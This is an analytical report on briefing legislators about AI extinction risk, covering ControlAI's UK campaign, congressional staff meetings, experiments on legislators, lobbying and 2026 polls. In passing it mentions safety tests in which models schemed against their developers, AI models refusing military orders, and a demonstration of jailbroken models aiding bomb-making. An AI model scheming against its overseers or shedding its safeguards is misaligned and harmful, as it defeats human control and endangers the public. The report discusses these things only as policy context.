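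If the chance of disaster by some date is 10 per cent, and the forecaster has it exactly right, the date will pass quietly nine times out of ten. How much a quiet year should change a legislator's mind depends on what the forecaster claimed. Take a senator who thinks it equally likely that the alarmed forecasters are right, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster within the year, or that the sceptics are, with a 0.1 per cent chance. After a quiet year, the senator's confidence in the alarmed forecasters should fall from 50 per cent to

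(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.999)

or about 44 per cent. But if the senator remembers them as saying that disaster would happen that year, their credibility falls to nothing. Most people will not do the sum, and opponents will quote the date without the probability.

Tornado warnings, about three quarters of which have been false alarms in the United States, give some idea of the harm false alarms can do. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions in 2009 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had recently been more common, presumably because fewer people took shelter. Residents see many tornado warnings and can learn how often to believe them. Congress may get only a few warnings about extinction, so one memorable false alarm could influence it more.

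Hinton's "maybe a year" is a deadline for safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe by September 2027 would not show whether he was right. He could reduce the damage by saying now what he expects to see by then, such as AI systems running a specified share of a company's research without supervision, and by agreeing to lower his estimate if it hasn't happened.

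## What briefings of legislators involve and what they have achieved

Most warnings about AI reach legislators in ordinary meetings, often through an aide, and the person giving the briefing is rarely as famous as Hinton. Two briefers have each described dozens of these meetings in detail. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts briefing members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023, while he worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Both briefers wanted legislators to act on extinction risk, so their accounts are better evidence of what happens in briefings than of how effective they are.

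### From the first email to the follow-up

Akash began with a short mass email to congressional aides who covered technology. He explained what his organisation did and said he was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI. So many aides replied that he doubted he could have got as many meetings on any other subject. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to the others worked better than she expected, as long as she sent reminders. Nobody got angry about them, and some people thanked her.

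Before a meeting, she looks up what the parliamentarian has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, tells American volunteers to read the "issues" page on the legislator's website. Its sample agenda for a half-hour meeting allots five minutes to introductions, ten to the problem and fifteen to everything else. ControlAI's British briefings lasted 45 minutes, and two people usually gave them.

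Akash mostly met with legislative assistants and the more junior legislative correspondents. He would ask whether they had questions or wanted to hear about his work, and they usually wanted him to start. He described the security risks of advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and then stopped for questions. Some aides asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China.

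Many also wanted to know whether Akash had draft legislation, and he didn't. An aide can mark up a two-page draft in an afternoon, but designing a licensing system from scratch would take weeks the aide doesn't have. Akash concluded that people take a briefer more seriously if there is a draft, and he later helped write one. He also regretted that his consultation response ran to more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he started bringing a one-page summary. García Martínez brings recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

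ControlAI ends its briefings by asking the legislator to take a specific action, such as signing a public statement. It therefore learns fairly quickly whether the meeting had any effect, which is otherwise hard to tell. Both briefers warn that their listeners are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. The briefers therefore pay more attention to what people do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or sending over a draft.

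By that standard, few of Akash's meetings mattered. Aides introduced him to two members of Congress. About four staffers, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. Three were Democrats and one was a Republican. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

### What listeners knew and what they doubted

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. In Washington, staffers asked Akash what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Members have since heard far more about AI, but their offices have no more staff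 than before.

Few people dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Akash had expected them to, and some said they already worried about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The more common problem was that people agreed with him but planned to do nothing, and were glad somebody else was working on it. Only about one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or playing a large part in someone else's. So a briefer who persuades an aide that the danger is real may still need to explain why the aide's own office should act.

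The British listeners raised more objections. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She answers such doubts by citing safety tests in which models schemed against their developers. The Hugging Face breach has probably made doubts about AI's abilities less common.

Some parliamentarians suspected that AI executives were talking about extinction to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct, since sincere people can be wrong.

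Others were defeatist, asking how governments that cannot even keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez uses the same example to argue that governments have to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. That is a reason to act early, but a defeatist could accept it and still doubt that the law would work.

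One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. The briefer suggests asking anyone who believes this whether boards always prevent harm. She also found that people assumed an AI system had to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developer, when it only has to work out that a strategy other than the intended one serves its goals better.

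Both briefers relied heavily on famous names. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. García Martínez found that if she only said AI might cause extinction, she had to prove it herself, as a stranger with no scientific standing. Parliamentarians who were handed the list of signatories would read it, sometimes remark that even Bill Gates had signed, and then want to know why these people were worried. Akash, who had helped to draft the statement, thought it had done more good than most of his other work.

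A list of signatories includes only people who agree. A legislator who reads the 2023 statement learns that many eminent people are worried, but not that others, such as Yann LeCun, disagree. The briefer can fix this by explaining how much estimates of the risk vary and why, although that takes several minutes of a short meeting.

García Martínez also warns against too much detail, because a parliamentarian who supports a campaign has to be able to explain why to constituents and colleagues. She therefore uses short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a model on data instead of writing its abilities line by line, and so do not fully understand the result. Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft also help, because people accept that companies must show these are safe before anyone uses them. However, such comparisons can lead the conversation away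 from AI.

### Extinction first, or one danger among several

Briefers disagree about which aspect of the problem to present first. ControlAI mentions extinction near the start. In 2023, Akash included loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement in a longer list of dangers, but rarely made them his main point.

The longer list has advantages. It can include things that already happen, such as criminals using AI to break into computers. An aide who finds an AI takeover far-fetched can still support the testing and reporting rules that would help with both threats. The longer list also lets the briefer start from the member's own interests. PauseAI suggests talking about lost jobs to a legislator who works on labour, and about malicious use of AI to one who works on national security. Akash thought some AI safety advocates in Washington would lose a little of their reputation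 for seriousness if they said everything they believed. One prominent specialist in AI governance told him not to approach Congress at all.

The main argument for mentioning extinction is honesty. García Martínez says that briefers who believe humanity faces extinction help nobody by hiding it. There is also a practical argument, which is that a member who has heard only about cybercrime may vote for a cybercrime law and consider the matter settled. Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, argues that countries will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if their leaders truly understand the danger. When ControlAI started, people wrongly told it that no legislator would sign a statement that mentioned extinction.

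Akash now agrees with much of this. Looking back on 2023, he said he would probably emphasise loss of control and recursive self-improvement more if he did it again. He has since put still more emphasis on sudden jumps in capability, partly because he thinks people are now readier to hear about them. His change of mind deserves some weight because he had used the other approach in dozens of meetings. But he did not compare the two approaches in similar offices, and ControlAI's figures cover only one of them. Those figures show that a briefing can name extinction without ending the conversation, but not whether a list of dangers would have won more support.

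The right frame may also depend on what the advocate wants. Someone who wants Congress to ban superintelligence has to explain why it is so dangerous, while someone who wants companies to report incidents can argue from cybersecurity alone. In its own statement, ControlAI cites the warnings about extinction, says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and praises specialised AI for science and medicine.

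### Experiments on legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran the experiment closest to these briefings, in a study published in 2023. Together with an AI policy organisation, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information about AI, a narrative about it, or a plainer control message. They measured engagement, for example whether anyone in the office clicked a link to learn more.

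Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control message, and the narrative raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The difference is too small to justify preferring stories to evidence, but it suggests that briefers can tell a story without losing much engagement, even on a technical subject.

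Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, offices' existing interest in AI cannot explain the difference. The result is therefore much stronger evidence than a campaign's own success rate. But a click takes a second and doesn't commit the member to anything, and the person who clicks may be an intern.

In a 2022 study, Nathan Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy disputes. Some of the findings suited Democrats better and some suited Republicans. Officials shifted their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence even when it was awkward for their own party.

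This is encouraging for briefers. The large reservation is that experts broadly agreed on Lee's findings but do not agree about extinction from AI, and officials may reasonably be slower to accept a disputed forecast than a settled result. Lee's respondents also answered a survey in private, without a party leader or lobbyist telling them the opposite. Neither study tested messages about extinction or involved members of Congress.

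Researchers can measure votes too. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random selection of state legislators. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Daniel Bergan found that emails from supporters of a smoking ban made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for it. Both cases concerned familiar subjects that voters could easily judge, so the effects might be smaller for AI, but researchers could run the same kind of test on it.

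### What ControlAI's British campaign achieved

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three advisers did the briefing, and they started with no contacts in Parliament.

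The assessment rates signing the statement as a high commitment, which is debatable. On extinction, the statement says only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, which is true. Its claim about national and global security is bolder. Signatories ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing anything the government had promised. Still, most politicians would be reluctant to put their names to a statement that mentions extinction.

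#### The conversion rate

García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5 per cent, excluding people who already supported the campaign before their meeting. The briefers may have improved, or ControlAI may have counted differently.

Neither rate measures how persuasive a briefing would be for an average parliamentarian, because people choose whether to accept the invitation. Those who accept are probably more worried about AI, or at least more curious. Some parliamentarians also signed without a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different parliamentarian who had not yet signed, a 48.5 per cent rate would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come another way, such as by email.

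Signatures may also be getting harder to collect. ControlAI had collected more than 110 by the end of January 2026, about eight a month, but added at most 15 in the three months to May. Perhaps the people easiest to persuade had already signed, or the staff were busy with NC12, the amendment on shutdown powers.

#### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found. The table gives the six that sought support from national politicians. The yearly rates are simple divisions.

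| Campaign | Who signed or joined | Number | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | MPs, peers and devolved members | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | MPs | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | MPs | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | MPs and peers | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 |
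| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | MPs | About 50 | About 3 years | 17 |
| Results UK, an anti-poverty charity | Members of all-party groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative MPs | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

The two left out are a pledge on Palestine, which 1,152 local councillors signed in about two months, and a Greenpeace drive that collected pledges from voters.

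ControlAI's campaign looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted. About 46 MPs signed, or 7 per cent of the Commons, at a rate of roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge signed up MPs more than twice as fast, and the Big Ask more than three times as fast. According to the assessment, these campaigns had large advantages. Most of the public already wanted a referendum on the EU before the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask had well over a hundred staff and about 200,000 letter-writers, and it only asked MPs to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI was asking about a danger that few MPs had heard of. Given these differences, it seems fair to call its progress "fast for a small team on an unfamiliar subject".

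The assessment also discloses a conflict of interest. Both its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft, and the conclusion recommends giving ControlAI more money. None of this makes the figures wrong, but the authors chose the comparison campaigns and judged how demanding each request was, and an outsider might have done either differently.

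A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. AI became much more capable between December 2024 and May 2026, and newspapers wrote more about its dangers. Some of the 125 might have spoken out anyway, and comparing ControlAI with climate campaigns of the 2000s cannot show how many.

#### From signatures to law

The campaign has led to two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee has approved time for a third elsewhere in Parliament. It also contributed to NC12, which a ControlAI supporter proposed. None of this has changed the law. The most useful comparison is The Big Ask. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after that campaign's launch and became law two years later. ControlAI's campaign reached 18 months in June 2026 with one backbench amendment before the Commons.

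ControlAI has used the same method abroad. One staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held several hearings on AI risk, with people from ControlAI among the witnesses. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by spring 2026, using the equivalent of just over one full-time worker. These counts give every office equal weight, though a committee chair has far more say over a bill than a new member of the minority party. Briefers may well find it easiest to get meetings with the least influential offices.

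### Who else is in the room

AI companies also brief governments, and do so far more often. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

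These figures leave out meetings with MPs and with ministers' political advisers, which nobody has to disclose. They also don't show what the companies asked for. Ministers have good reasons to meet a company that might build a data centre or supply a hospital, and some of the 530 meetings may have had nothing to do with regulation. But the contrast matters because ministers decide what goes into government bills, which a backbencher who signs a statement usually can't do.

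Money can also improve access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group request meetings with 191 US congressional offices. Members of Congress or their senior staff took part three to four times as often when the request revealed that the people attending were donors. AI companies and their investors have plenty of money to donate. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates of both parties, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

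### Congress in April 2026

Congress heard about AI from several sources in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members raising many worries, including fake pornography, energy use, federal workers' use of chatbots, and models that might refuse military orders. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was delighted by an automated factory and wanted to know how districts could attract AI firms.

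Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards, and imagined the house being on fire in ten years. The members were anxious about different things, and the meeting produced no common request.

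Six days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security research centre invited all House members to a closed demonstration. Members could try "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been bypassed, and researchers showed how such models could help a person build a bomb or plan an attack (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*). Such a demonstration deals with the chicken-recipe problem better than an argument can. But it shows people misusing AI, so a member could leave alarmed about terrorists without having thought about loss of control.

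Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April that the two companies had also briefed the same committee's staff, in one of the first briefings on what their new models could do in cyberattacks. The staff could hardly have learned this from anyone else, since Anthropic had not released its model to the public. Relying on the companies for an account of the danger is a problem, though, because Congress might regulate them.

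### What constituents told members

Legislators also learn about AI from voters. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Neither party has gained much from this concern. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

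CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey from the week of Hinton's briefing. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A senator could cite this survey to support safety rules or to oppose a pause.

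The midterm elections are harder to interpret. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Yet Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a *Newsweek* event that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both results can be right, because people can call any number of issues "major" when asked about each one, but have to choose when asked what decided their vote. The 56 per cent figure also combines AI with data centres, so it may include voters who are angry about electricity bills but have no opinion about superintelligence.

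The local votes were clearer. The side against development won 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most self-identified Republicans also opposed having one nearby, though most of them still voted Republican. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control.

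Advocates who warn about extinction cannot simply claim these votes as their own. ControlAI refuses to support halts to data-centre building because, it says, they do not deal with superintelligence. It has instead helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to ban superintelligence. In Britain, more than 10,000 such emails led to perhaps five to ten signatures.

### Whether briefings, incidents or voters moved Congress

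Congress passed no AI safety law in 2026. Its activity consisted of bills, letters and a few votes, many of them soon after the Hugging Face breach. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the breach spurred on lawmakers who were already worried about the hacking abilities of new models. But Lieu's bill and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act both predate OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach may have sped up bills more than it changed lawmakers' minds.

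Hinton's briefing in September cannot explain the two bills most closely linked to it. Sanders and Casar had published a summary of their ban almost two weeks earlier, and Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill on the day of the briefing. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by that morning the chance to act before the elections was already "essentially shut". The briefing may still have affected attendees who had no bill of their own, but there is no public record of what they thought beforehand.

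Voters probably had more influence over which measure advanced. The Senate took up the bill on household energy costs six days after the elections, and the bill was much closer to voters' complaints than to anything Hinton or ControlAI had asked for. But the timing is weak evidence of voters' influence, because senators had introduced the bill in September.

Warnings might matter mostly by persuading a few legislators to commit to the issue, who then wait for an opportunity to act. When ControlAI began its campaign, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, which may help explain why he had a bill ready in July. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, but his bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

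These influences are hard to separate, as one member's record shows. At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and its effect on the climate. By September she was supporting a permanent ban on superintelligence. The breach, months of news coverage and an election campaign all happened in between, and any of them could have persuaded her, as could a meeting that nobody reported.

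ControlAI could easily collect better evidence by briefing congressional offices in random order, since it cannot brief them all at once. Suppose it briefed 100 offices now and another 100 three months later. If, by the end of those three months, 15 offices in the first group and 5 in the second had taken some public step, such as sponsoring a bill, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. A gap of 8 to 5 could easily be chance. If another breach happened during the three months, both groups would hear the same news, so the difference between them would still show the effect of the briefings. It might also show whether briefed offices respond more strongly to such events.

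To test the influence of voters instead, a researcher could repeat the New Mexico experiment by polling every district about AI safety and sending the results to a randomly chosen half of the members. It would be cheaper to compare districts that held votes on data centres in November with similar districts that did not. That comparison would be less reliable, because the districts that held votes were probably more worried to begin with.
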